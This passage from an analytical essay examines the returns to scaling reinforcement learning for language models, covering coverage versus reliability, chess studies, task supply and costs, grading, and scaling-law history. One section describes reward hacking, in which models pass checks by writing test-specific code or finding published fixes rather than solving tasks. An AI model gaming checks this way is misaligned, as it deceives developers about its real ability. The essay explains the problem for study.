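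This distinction matters less for the question of returns than it seems to. A developer gets no benefit from a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts, so RL that makes it appear in most attempts has added a usable ability. The returns depend on how rare a solution can be before RL stops finding it.

There is little evidence on frontier models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* made a rough check using the length of tasks OpenAI's models can handle, measured in human working time. From GPT-4 to o1, this length grew from 5 to 39 minutes with one attempt and from 24 to 151 minutes with eight. If RL were the only cause of the growth since 2023 and worked as Yue and colleagues describe, the commenter would have expected the improvement with eight attempts to be barely half as large as with one. The two were close, at 6.3 times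 with eight attempts and 7.8 times with one.

The comparison can't separate the effect of RL from other improvements between GPT-4 and o1. It also used only eight attempts, far fewer than base models needed to catch up with RL-trained models in Yue and colleagues' tests. Still, it suggests that frontier models improved in more than reliability over that period.

### Problems that never earn a reward

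If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, 16 rollouts have a 1.6% chance of producing at least one success. Over ten passes through the problems, that chance rises to only 15%, and in the other 85% of cases the model learns nothing from the problem. With 512 rollouts, the chance is 40% on each pass, which helps explain why the larger groups in *BroRL* restarted a stalled run.

The pre-trained model's limits can flatten a curve early. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) applied ordinary RL to a model that looks for small details in large images. On hard images, accuracy rose from the base model's 42.5% to 53.8% by step 10, but fell to 50.0% by step 200. In the first 50 steps, 44.1% of the groups of rollouts contained no correct answer. Giving harder problems more rollouts did little to raise the plateau, so extra attempts do not always overcome the limit.

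The hardest problems can also stay unsolved while results on other difficult ones improve a lot. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026), RL helped most on problems that the model had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts. But ten of the 156 test problems went unsolved in every condition, and leading models also struggled with many of those ten.

*POPE* (2026) describes how a model sharpens its answers to easy problems and stops learning from hard ones, with each effect reinforcing the other. It proposes guiding the model with part of a correct solution so that some rollouts succeed and earn a reward. The model can then learn from its own successful attempts.

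Yang's results for this kind of remedy are less encouraging. Two of the 20 released models, QuestA and KnowRL, were trained with added knowledge or hints, and their reach was at most 1.8 points. In a small experiment, Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics and, for problems it almost never solved, tried five ways of supplying the physical setup. The help changed the model during training, but Yang could not show that it carried over to new problems better than plain RL.

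*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) has the strongest evidence that RL can succeed after a long run of failures. In its coding experiments, models suddenly learned some previously unsolved tasks after hundreds or thousands of steps. A developer who stopped training before then would conclude that those tasks were beyond the base model. The paper recommends starting with denser rewards, which give credit for partial progress, and replaying past successes. It warns that a model trained on a large mixed set of problems may see each hard one too rarely for this sudden learning to happen.

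### What RL changed in chess models

It is hard to tell whether a solution written in ordinary language is new, because a model can word the same idea in many ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* avoids this problem by using chess, where each position has a limited number of legal moves and researchers can estimate how likely a model is to choose each one.

The study pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The models then learned from examples to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, were then trained with RL on chess puzzles, where a model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move. The RL runs started from checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training, and the study covered 36 combinations of pre-training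 and RL.

The researchers sampled 128 pieces of reasoning for each position to estimate the probability of every move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, leaving the correct one outside the top three.

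A move with a probability just under 5% isn't very rare, since it would turn up in more than half of all groups of 16 attempts. The case for RL adding new abilities looks stronger when a solution combines several moves. If a puzzle needs three correct moves and the model plays each with a probability of 5%, it solves the puzzle once in 8,000 attempts on average, and has only a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Raising each probability to 50% brings the rate to one in eight, which gives the model a practically new solution made of moves it could already play. The chess researchers cite a 2025 argument by Yuan and colleagues that RL creates abilities in a similar way, by combining skills from pre-training.

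RL also strengthened wrong moves, which suggests that the pre-trained model does limit what RL can add. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, although pass@1 kept rising. Extra pre-training often improved pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. After RL, the models considered more alternatives but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

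### A joint law for pre-training and RL

The chess study also measured how pre-training affects the RL curve. Its law for pass@1 is

R(C_RL, N, T) = f(L_pt(N, T)) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

*C*_RL is the RL compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of pre-training tokens. *L*_pt is the pre-training loss, measured on human games that the model has not seen. The function *f* converts that loss into the score the model would reach after a reference amount of RL compute, *C*_ref, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ FLOP. The function *g* is the slope of the RL curve. The last bracket is the number of tenfold steps by which the run's RL compute is above or below the reference.

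Lower pre-training loss strongly predicted a higher score. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 when the researchers set the reference at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 0.99 when they set it at 10²⁰ FLOP. Pre-training loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than scores before RL.

Models that had seen more pre-training tokens had steeper slopes. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the token count was 0.84. Larger models also had steeper slopes, but size had less effect than token count.

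The next table applies this to two invented base models. The weaker scores 50% at the reference compute and has a slope of 8 points. The stronger scores 56% and has a slope of 10 points.

| RL compute (FLOP) | Weaker base model | Stronger base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 34% | 36% | 2 points |
| 10¹⁹ | 42% | 46% | 4 points |
| 10²⁰ | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| 10²¹ | 58% | 66% | 8 points |

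The weaker model needs 5.6 times as much RL compute to match the stronger model's 56%, and ten times as much to match its 66%. The researchers found that a better base model left RL less to do only on the easier puzzles, which strong models had nearly solved already.

The same law can be used to estimate how to divide a compute budget between pre-training and RL. The researchers combined it with a standard formula for pre-training loss and simulated 400 splits of each budget. The best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did. Compute for the two stages should therefore grow at nearly the same rate. If the total grew a hundredfold while the RL share went from 20% to 28%, RL compute would grow 140-fold and pre-training compute 90-fold.

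Those shares are for pass@1. A developer who cared about coverage would put more into pre-training.

### From chess to language models

To test the pattern on text, the researchers pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on the same worked solutions, and then applied RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

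This supports the general pattern, but all 14 checkpoints come from one main pre-training run and have the same size, so the experiment can't show what a larger model would change. Loss also fell as the token count rose, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the slope.

The chess experiments differ greatly from frontier training in both scale and task. The simulated budgets stop at 10²¹ FLOP, while Anthropic's ceiling for most of its 2026 models is 10²⁶. Chess has exact rules and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each puzzle has one correct solution. A model that fixes software or writes a research plan also needs knowledge of the world, and its work is harder to grade. The researchers warn against using the chess figures as quantitative predictions for language models. Their finding that better pre-training raises the RL curve is the most likely to carry over. The best split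 of 20% to 28% probably won't, and xAI and Cursor have already gone well above it.

### Larger models

Larger language models also seem to get more from RL. In the ScaleRL experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout had a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout differs from the smaller model in more than size, so pre-training may account for part of the advantage.

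DeepSeek got much better results by training smaller models on a larger model's answers than by running RL on them directly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek ran large-scale RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, which then scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another model of that size scored 72.6% after distillation, in which it learned to imitate answers from the much larger R1. A 32-billion-parameter model was clearly large enough to reach the higher score, but RL did not get it there. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can widen coverage where RL does not.

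Size brings diminishing returns of its own. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were simple ones whose length the researchers could vary, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. They modelled the chance of solving a task of length *n* as

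p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

The chance starts at *p*₀ for very short tasks and falls towards *p*∞ for very long ones. A larger *ν* makes it fall more slowly, so the model can handle longer tasks.

For addition, *ν* grew roughly as *N* to the power of 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lets a model handle lists about 1.6 times as long. The largest model had 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its *ν* was about 14 times as large (364 numbers versus 26). For correct answers on tasks of the same length, the larger models used about as many tokens as the smaller ones, although each token took more compute to generate.

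The manageable length grows less than proportionally with model size, but the gains are still substantial because each doubling of size multiplies that length by the same factor. However, these models were distilled from R1, so the study doesn't measure how quickly gains grow with size under RL. In Tan and colleagues' RL runs, the advantage of larger models eventually levelled off.

### A new curve for each base model

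For small open models on mathematics tests, most of the evidence suggests that RL mainly improves reliability. The best evidence that it adds new abilities comes from long training on varied tasks and from problems that the base model rarely solves. Frontier developers train on far more tasks with far more compute, so RL is more likely to have added new abilities to their models, but none has published a comparison of coverage between a base model and its RL version.

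A better base model helps under either view. If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, better pre-training gives it more abilities to work on, as the pass@16 results in chess suggest. If RL combines existing abilities into new ones, a better base model has more abilities to combine and solves more hard problems often enough to earn a first reward. In both cases, RL on the new model follows a new curve, probably with a higher ceiling.

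A company whose scores have levelled off on one base model may therefore have little to gain from more reinforcement learning on that model, but much to gain from reinforcement learning on a better one. Cursor switched base models for Composer 2, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss during 2026 suggests that developers have recently had better base models to switch to.

Repeating RL on a new pre-trained model costs money, because the changes from earlier RL are in the old model's parameters. A company that spent $500 million on RL for its last model may have to spend a similar sum to bring the new one to the same stage. Distillation can reduce this cost if the new model first learns from the old one's successful answers, as Nvidia's models did from DeepSeek's and Microsoft's did from OpenAI's. The returns to RL over several generations depend partly on how quickly pre-training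 improves and how much that improvement costs.

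## What could stop the scale-up besides the cost of compute?

A company with a strong base model and the money for ten times as much RL still has to find suitable tasks, grade the attempts correctly and wait for the model to finish them. None of these has stopped the scale-up so far. Developers seem able to buy or generate plenty of coding tasks. Reliable grading is much harder to extend to other kinds of work, and very long tasks slow training down in a way that extra chips can't fix.

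### Tasks wear out

In RL training like DeepSeek's, the model learns nothing from a group of 16 rollouts if all of them succeed or all of them fail, because every reward then equals the group's average. If 15 succeed and one fails, each success gets a value of +0.26 and the failure gets −3.87, so the model learns mainly what to avoid.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes both successes and failures is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

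| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 50% | over 99% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

Tasks therefore become less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. A problem that the model solves half the time is useful in nearly every group, but once training has raised the success rate to 99%, about 85% of the compute spent on that problem is wasted. A developer who wants to run ten times as much RL needs harder problems to replace the ones the model has learned.

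Barber and Denain, in a post for Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that sell them training environments. An environment is the software the model works in, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, and a task adds an instruction and a grader. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, and including some tasks the model can't do yet, since they may become learnable later in the run.

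### What tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and that a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

The compute spent on a task can cost about as much as the task itself. In an example from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, this costs $480, or $2,400 if the task is used five times across research and production runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to pay for good ones, and $15 per million tokens looks more like a retail price than a developer's own cost.

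Even so, the example gives a rough idea of how many tasks a large run needs. At $480 for each use of a task, $1 billion of compute pays for about 2.1 million uses. If the model could use each task only once, the developer would need 2.1 million tasks, which would cost $4.2 billion at $2,000 each. If the model could use each task 25 times, which Tan and colleagues found harmless for mathematics problems, the developer would need 83,000 tasks, which would cost $167 million. How often a developer can reuse tasks mostly determines whether they are a minor expense or cost more than the compute.

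Spending on environments still looks small next to spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though Anthropic has not confirmed the figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure, for all purposes, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year would be about a fortieth of what it spends on compute and infrastructure.

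The suppliers are growing quickly. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that came from foundation-model developers, though the revenue covers expert data of all kinds, not only environments. In October, another supplier, micro1, said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

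Spending more money doesn't guarantee more good tasks. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, and one said only quality control was holding back sales. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many of the website copies for sale are too buggy to train on.

### Generating tasks automatically

Software is the easiest field in which to generate tasks without experts, because programmers have already written the tests. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks. The method starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from about 30,000 public repositories. A language model works out how to install each project. The system then runs the project's tests before and after the programmer's change, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the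 change, all the failing tests pass after it, and no other test starts failing. The filters kept 21,336 candidates, just under 5%.

A second method, SWE-smith, inserts new bugs into working code and keeps those that break at least one existing test. It can produce many tasks from a single repository, and a developer can run both methods on the same code. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for their private code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so automatic methods already work at about 30% of the scale in the example above, which needed 83,000 tasks.

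These methods make it unlikely that developers will run short of coding tasks soon. They help less with jobs like preparing a tax return or negotiating a contract, which have no archive of finished work with tests attached.

### Passing the check without doing the task

RL rewards a model for passing a check, and training strengthens whatever behavior passes it. In a coding task, for example, a model earns the same reward of 1 whether it fixes the bug or writes a program that returns the expected outputs for the tested cases and fails on everything else. Researchers call passing the check without doing the intended task reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees also mentioned models that searched for a published solution or found the fix in a later version of the repository.

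Reward hacking can get worse as training continues. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 uses a shortcut that always passes the check, while genuine attempts pass 30% of the time. Training makes the shortcut more common because it gets a higher average reward. If the ratio of shortcut attempts to genuine ones doubles every 20 updates, the shortcut accounts for about 3% of attempts after 100 updates, half after 200 and 97% after 300. Someone who read a few hundred attempts at the start would probably not have seen it.

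Longer training also makes the model more capable, and so potentially better at finding shortcuts. Once it has learned the tasks it can do without shortcuts, the remaining tasks are more likely to be ones it can earn a reward on only by taking one. The training score would then keep rising while performance on real work stalled or fell. A developer could mistake this for healthy scaling or, if looking only at outside tests, for the limit of RL itself.

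Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in an environment, and that a reliable grader takes many rounds of revision. But they also said that models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year, so the problem won't necessarily grow faster than people can fix it. Some sellers of environments now grade the method as well as the result. Stanciuc reports that Plato, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for AI agents, checks whether the agent followed the rules while reaching its answer.

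A check can also be too weak to reward good work. Many programs may pass the same tests, and some will be much easier to maintain than others. RL won't train the model to favor the more maintainable programs unless the grader scores them higher.

### Work without an automatic check

At first, RL worked best in fields where answers were easy to verify. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 improved most in those fields. For other work, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade each attempt.

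To grade a memo advising a client on tax, a tax lawyer might write a rubric that gives three points for identifying the right rule, two for the correct amount and one for a clear recommendation. A memo that gets only the amount wrong earns four of the six points. Because rubrics give partial credit, 16 memos will rarely all get the same score, and the model can learn from a task it has never completed correctly. But the language model that grades the memos may give credit for a confident paragraph that only sounds right, and RL will then teach the model being trained to write more paragraphs like it.

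Writing rubrics also requires a supply of experts. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to automate this. They expect model-written rubrics to improve as models do.

There is some evidence of progress on this kind of work. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as making slides or filing a tax return for an invented person. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, with no automatic check. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time of Kourabi and Patel's article, matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons. The score reflects everything OpenAI did to build the model, so we can't tell from it how much came from RL with rubrics. Expert comparison would also be far too slow and expensive to supply the reward for millions of rollouts.

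### Transfer between kinds of work

If training on mathematics and code made a model better at everything else, developers would need few rubrics. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely helped with code or science, but their runs were modest and used a single subject. One founder who sells tasks told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking.

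In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord guesses that RL gives a model depth in the areas it trains on without much breadth. His example is DeepMind's early work on Atari games, where training an agent on one game usually made it harder for it to learn another. Those agents started with no general knowledge, so they are a weak guide to language models. SemiAnalysis gives an example of breadth in OpenAI's o3, which could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in, reasoning and running calculations, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so.

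*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, suggests that pre-training doesn't transfer very far either. It looks general because its text covers so many subjects that the model has practiced a little of nearly everything. This supports Amodei's expectation that RL will become more general as the tasks become more varied. It also means developers may have to build tasks and graders for each new field, which would make the supply problem hardest in the fields where they still have the most to gain.

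### One bit from ten thousand tokens

In his essay, Ord also sets out in full the argument about information that he used to explain RL's shallow slope. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, the model predicts a token and then sees the right one. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the right token can supply at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits once the model predicts most text fairly well.

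In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets one result for a whole rollout. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in that result is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds in 10% of attempts and 0.08 bits when it succeeds in 1%. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than late pre-training. Ord guesses that the agent tasks at the limit of o3's ability needed about a million tokens each, which would make the reward supply 3 million times less information per token than late pre-training.

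The gap is also growing as developers move to longer tasks, which could flatten the RL curve. Ord expects this to get worse as developers train models to work independently for days or weeks.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less from either kind of training. He adds that the bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little.

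*How Can LLM RL Work* bases its reply mainly on that last point. Most of the information in pre-training goes toward predicting tokens that have no bearing on whether the model can do a given task, and this obscures the useful part. The reward in RL is sparse, but all of it concerns the task. The essay's best argument compares RL with imitation learning on the same text. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides a signal at every token, as in pre-training. By Ord's count, this should be far better than RL, but the essay reports that it does worse in practice.

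The essay adds that RL often produces large gains within ten steps, which would be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. The visual-search model in the previous section, for example, made its whole gain by step 10. The essay calls its theory speculative and gives no measurements of its own, but these observations are hard to explain by counting bits alone.

*How Can LLM RL Work* agrees with Ord that RL supplies too little information to teach a model a language, or anything else far from what it can already do. Developers therefore often add a stage before RL called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work they want from it. Ord's argument is a good explanation of why RL depends on earlier training, but a poor way to predict how many points the next tenfold increase in RL compute will add.

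### Getting more from each rollout

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If an agent carries out 60 sensible commands and then deletes the wrong file, training discourages all 61. One remedy is a critic, a second network that estimates at each point how likely the attempt is to succeed. If the estimate falls from 70% to 10% after one command, most of the blame goes to that command. An older algorithm, PPO, works this way, but most open projects dropped critics after DeepSeek-R1 because critics take extra memory and their estimates can be unreliable.

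*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two algorithms in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI. Most runs trained small networks on simulated control tasks, and 96 trained language models to do mathematics or operate a computer through typed commands. Critics helped most when each update used few rollouts. On the computer tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 rollouts per update, but the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048.

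PPO can need much less compute than GRPO when each update uses few rollouts. PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute, an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. When both used 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less compute, because it had no critic to train. The computer tasks had only one training run per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

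Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for how closely an update points in the best direction:

expected alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

*B* is the number of rollouts in the update and *ν* is the noise in each one. The ceiling *c* is the alignment the method would reach with unlimited rollouts. A critic usually reduces the noise, but its mistakes lower the ceiling. Adding rollouts reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the ceiling, so a critic's advantage shrinks as updates get larger.

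The noise measurements also quantify the problem with long tasks that worries Ord. When Wei and colleagues applied GRPO's critic-free calculation to attempts by a simulated running robot, *ν* was 144 when an attempt lasted 5 actions and 4,032 when it lasted 200. An update with 1,024 attempts reaches 94% of its ceiling on the short task and 45% on the long one. Reaching 94% on the long task takes 28 times as many attempts, each 40 times as long, for a total of 1,120 times as many actions.

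The increase may be much gentler for language models, which start with far more knowledge than these small networks. But Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in their language models, where GRPO needed larger updates to catch up on the computer tasks than on mathematics. Critics are therefore unlikely to help a frontier developer much on short problems, where large updates are practical, though they may be worth using on tasks so long that even a big budget allows few rollouts.

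### Waiting for long tasks

More chips let a model make more attempts at once, but they do little to speed up any one attempt, because the model writes tokens one at a time. An update also has to wait for the attempts it learns from. The table shows how long training would take at 100 tokens a second with 200 updates, as in Wei and colleagues' computer tasks, and with 10,400, as in R1-Zero. It excludes the time for the updates themselves and for any software the model uses.

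| Length of each rollout | Time per update | 200 updates | 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 100 seconds | 5.6 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 tokens | 17 minutes | 2.3 days | 4 months |
| 1 million tokens | 2.8 hours | 23 days | 3.3 years |

Mechanize cites an Epoch AI estimate that rollouts, the transcripts of models' work, grow about fivefold in length each year. If that continues and models write no faster, a run of 200 updates that takes 2.3 days now would take 58 days in two years.

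Developers can avoid some of the waiting by letting the model start new attempts before the old ones have finished. Each attempt then trains a slightly newer version of the model than the one that started it. Wei and colleagues allowed a gap of up to four versions. With that limit, the system can make about four updates in the time one attempt takes, which would cut the 23 days in the table to about six.

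A larger gap would save more time but could damage the training. *How Can LLM RL Work* describes RL on language models as extremely sensitive to outdated rollouts, with even moderate gaps causing plateaus or instability. A developer can also make fewer, larger updates, or use chips that generate tokens faster. Running fewer rollouts at once on each chip speeds up each one, as Kourabi and Patel note, but the same hardware then produces fewer in total.

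Faster chips can't shorten a task whose result depends on events in the world. If a model runs a sales campaign for a month, the developer can run 10,000 campaigns in parallel, but the results all arrive at the end of the month and can inform only a few updates. Simulated workplaces avoid the wait, provided that the simulated customers behave enough like real ones. For now, elapsed time is a stronger reason than the count of bits to doubt that RL on longer and longer tasks can keep scaling at its early pace.

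### The experiments behind each run

The cost of a final training run doesn't include the work of choosing its recipe, tasks and rewards. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

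These estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of computation is probably smaller than their share of spending. The MiniMax figure falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. The estimates also don't separate RL from pre-training, and OpenAI's is from a year when RL was still a small part of training.

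If a developer spends $100 million on pre-training and $100 million on RL, the next tenfold increase in RL raises the cost of the final run from $200 million to $1.1 billion. To show what the shares could mean for that increase, the table adds the other research compute, first held constant and then growing in proportion.

| Share spent on final runs | Total research compute now | After the increase, other research unchanged | After the increase, other research in proportion |
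|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.9 billion |

At OpenAI's share, the increase costs $0.9 billion if the developer can rely on the experiments it already runs, and $9.4 billion if every experiment has to grow with the final run. Denain and Wu's figures cover only a single period for each company, so we can't tell from them which amount is closer to the truth.

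A company that follows others can skip some experiments by copying what worked. That might explain MiniMax's higher share, although Z.ai was in a similar position and its share was close to OpenAI's. A company at the frontier has no one to copy. The work of Khatri and colleagues suggests that it can't do all its testing in short runs either, because a recipe that leads in a short run can fall behind in a long one. Their largest run took 100,000 of the more than 400,000 GPU-hours in the study, so even there most of the compute went to finding out what to run. Unless developers get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, much of their research spending will have to grow with the size of the runs.

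## What happened when earlier methods were scaled up?

Pre-training researchers once faced the same problem of judging large runs from small ones. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much compute for each generation as for the one before, so each new model was far outside the range of earlier ones. These scale-ups succeeded, although the recipe behind some of them had a serious flaw that went unnoticed for two years. Researchers who scaled up RL in games also found regular trends, though a few stopped holding. People on both sides of the argument about reasoning models now cite this history.

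### The first scaling law for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that pre-training loss followed a power law in compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

*C*₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundredfold increase lowers it by about 21%. The trend showed no sign of leveling off, but the team knew it eventually had to, because no model can predict text perfectly.

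A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus was disappointment, because OpenAI seemed to have spent a fortune on moderate gains in benchmark scores. Gwern had drawn the opposite lesson in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, noting with surprise that such a large increase in size had not produced the diminishing returns many people expected. GPT-4's performance later showed that the disappointed readers were wrong, but this was far from obvious beforehand. Amodei, who worked on the 2020 scaling law, told Dwarkesh Patel that when he first saw the trend in 2019, he thought it had perhaps a 50% chance of leading where he hoped.

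Kaplan and colleagues also guessed where the trend might end. Their recipe put most extra compute into larger models, so the amount of training text grew slowly. Beyond some point, the compute trend therefore predicted a lower loss than was possible with that much text, according to a separate trend they had measured. They put this point at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Their laws had to fail by then, and they speculated that models might also have extracted all the reliable information in text.

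Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 24 times the central guess for the ceiling and more than twice the top of the range. Language models kept improving well beyond that. Kaplan and colleagues had called the ceiling a conjecture, but they based it on the best curves available at the time, and it was still too low.

### A recipe that looked like a limit

Part of the trouble was the recipe for balancing model size and training text. Under the 2020 recipe, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance, and concluded that model size and text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

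They traced the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and normally shrinks over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and used the loss partway through a run to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. A run stopped partway hasn't had its small final updates, so short runs looked worse than they would have been with a schedule of the right length. Many of the 2020 models were also too small to show a slight curve in the relationship between compute and loss.

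To test the new recipe, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and took much less compute to run. Its balance between text and parameters was unusual, as the last column of the table shows.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
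|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other two terms are the loss added by having limited amounts of each. Developers had kept *D* near 300 billion while *N* grew, so the last term stayed the same. If they had kept increasing only *N*, the loss would have levelled off at E + B/D^β. Anyone who plotted loss against model size could have mistaken that plateau for the limit of pre-training, even though training on more text would have lowered the loss further.

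The correction also removes most of the conflict behind the 2020 guess. Under the old recipe, the lowest loss that the data law allowed fell roughly as C^−0.03, more slowly than the C^−0.05 predicted by the compute law. If text grows with the square root of compute, the same data law gives about C^−0.048, so the two fall at nearly the same rate.

The better recipe removed an apparent limit, but it uses up text much faster, which brings a real limit closer, the supply of good text. Extending Chinchilla's balance to 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 18 trillion tokens, and extending it to 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 180 trillion.

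The arithmetic fix that raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments is a similar case. Large laboratories worked on pre-training for years before anyone noticed its mistake, so RL recipes probably still contain mistakes that no one has found.

### The "wall" of late 2024

By November 2024, GPT-4 was 20 months old and no model had improved on it as much as it had improved on GPT-3. Journalists reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller step forward, and many people concluded that scaling up pre-training no longer produced large gains. OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably hoped to call it GPT-5.

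Developers had done little scaling to judge by. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, a threefold increase lowers the loss by only about 5%. People were comparing the progress since GPT-4 with the results of earlier hundredfold increases in compute, though nobody had made another increase of that size.

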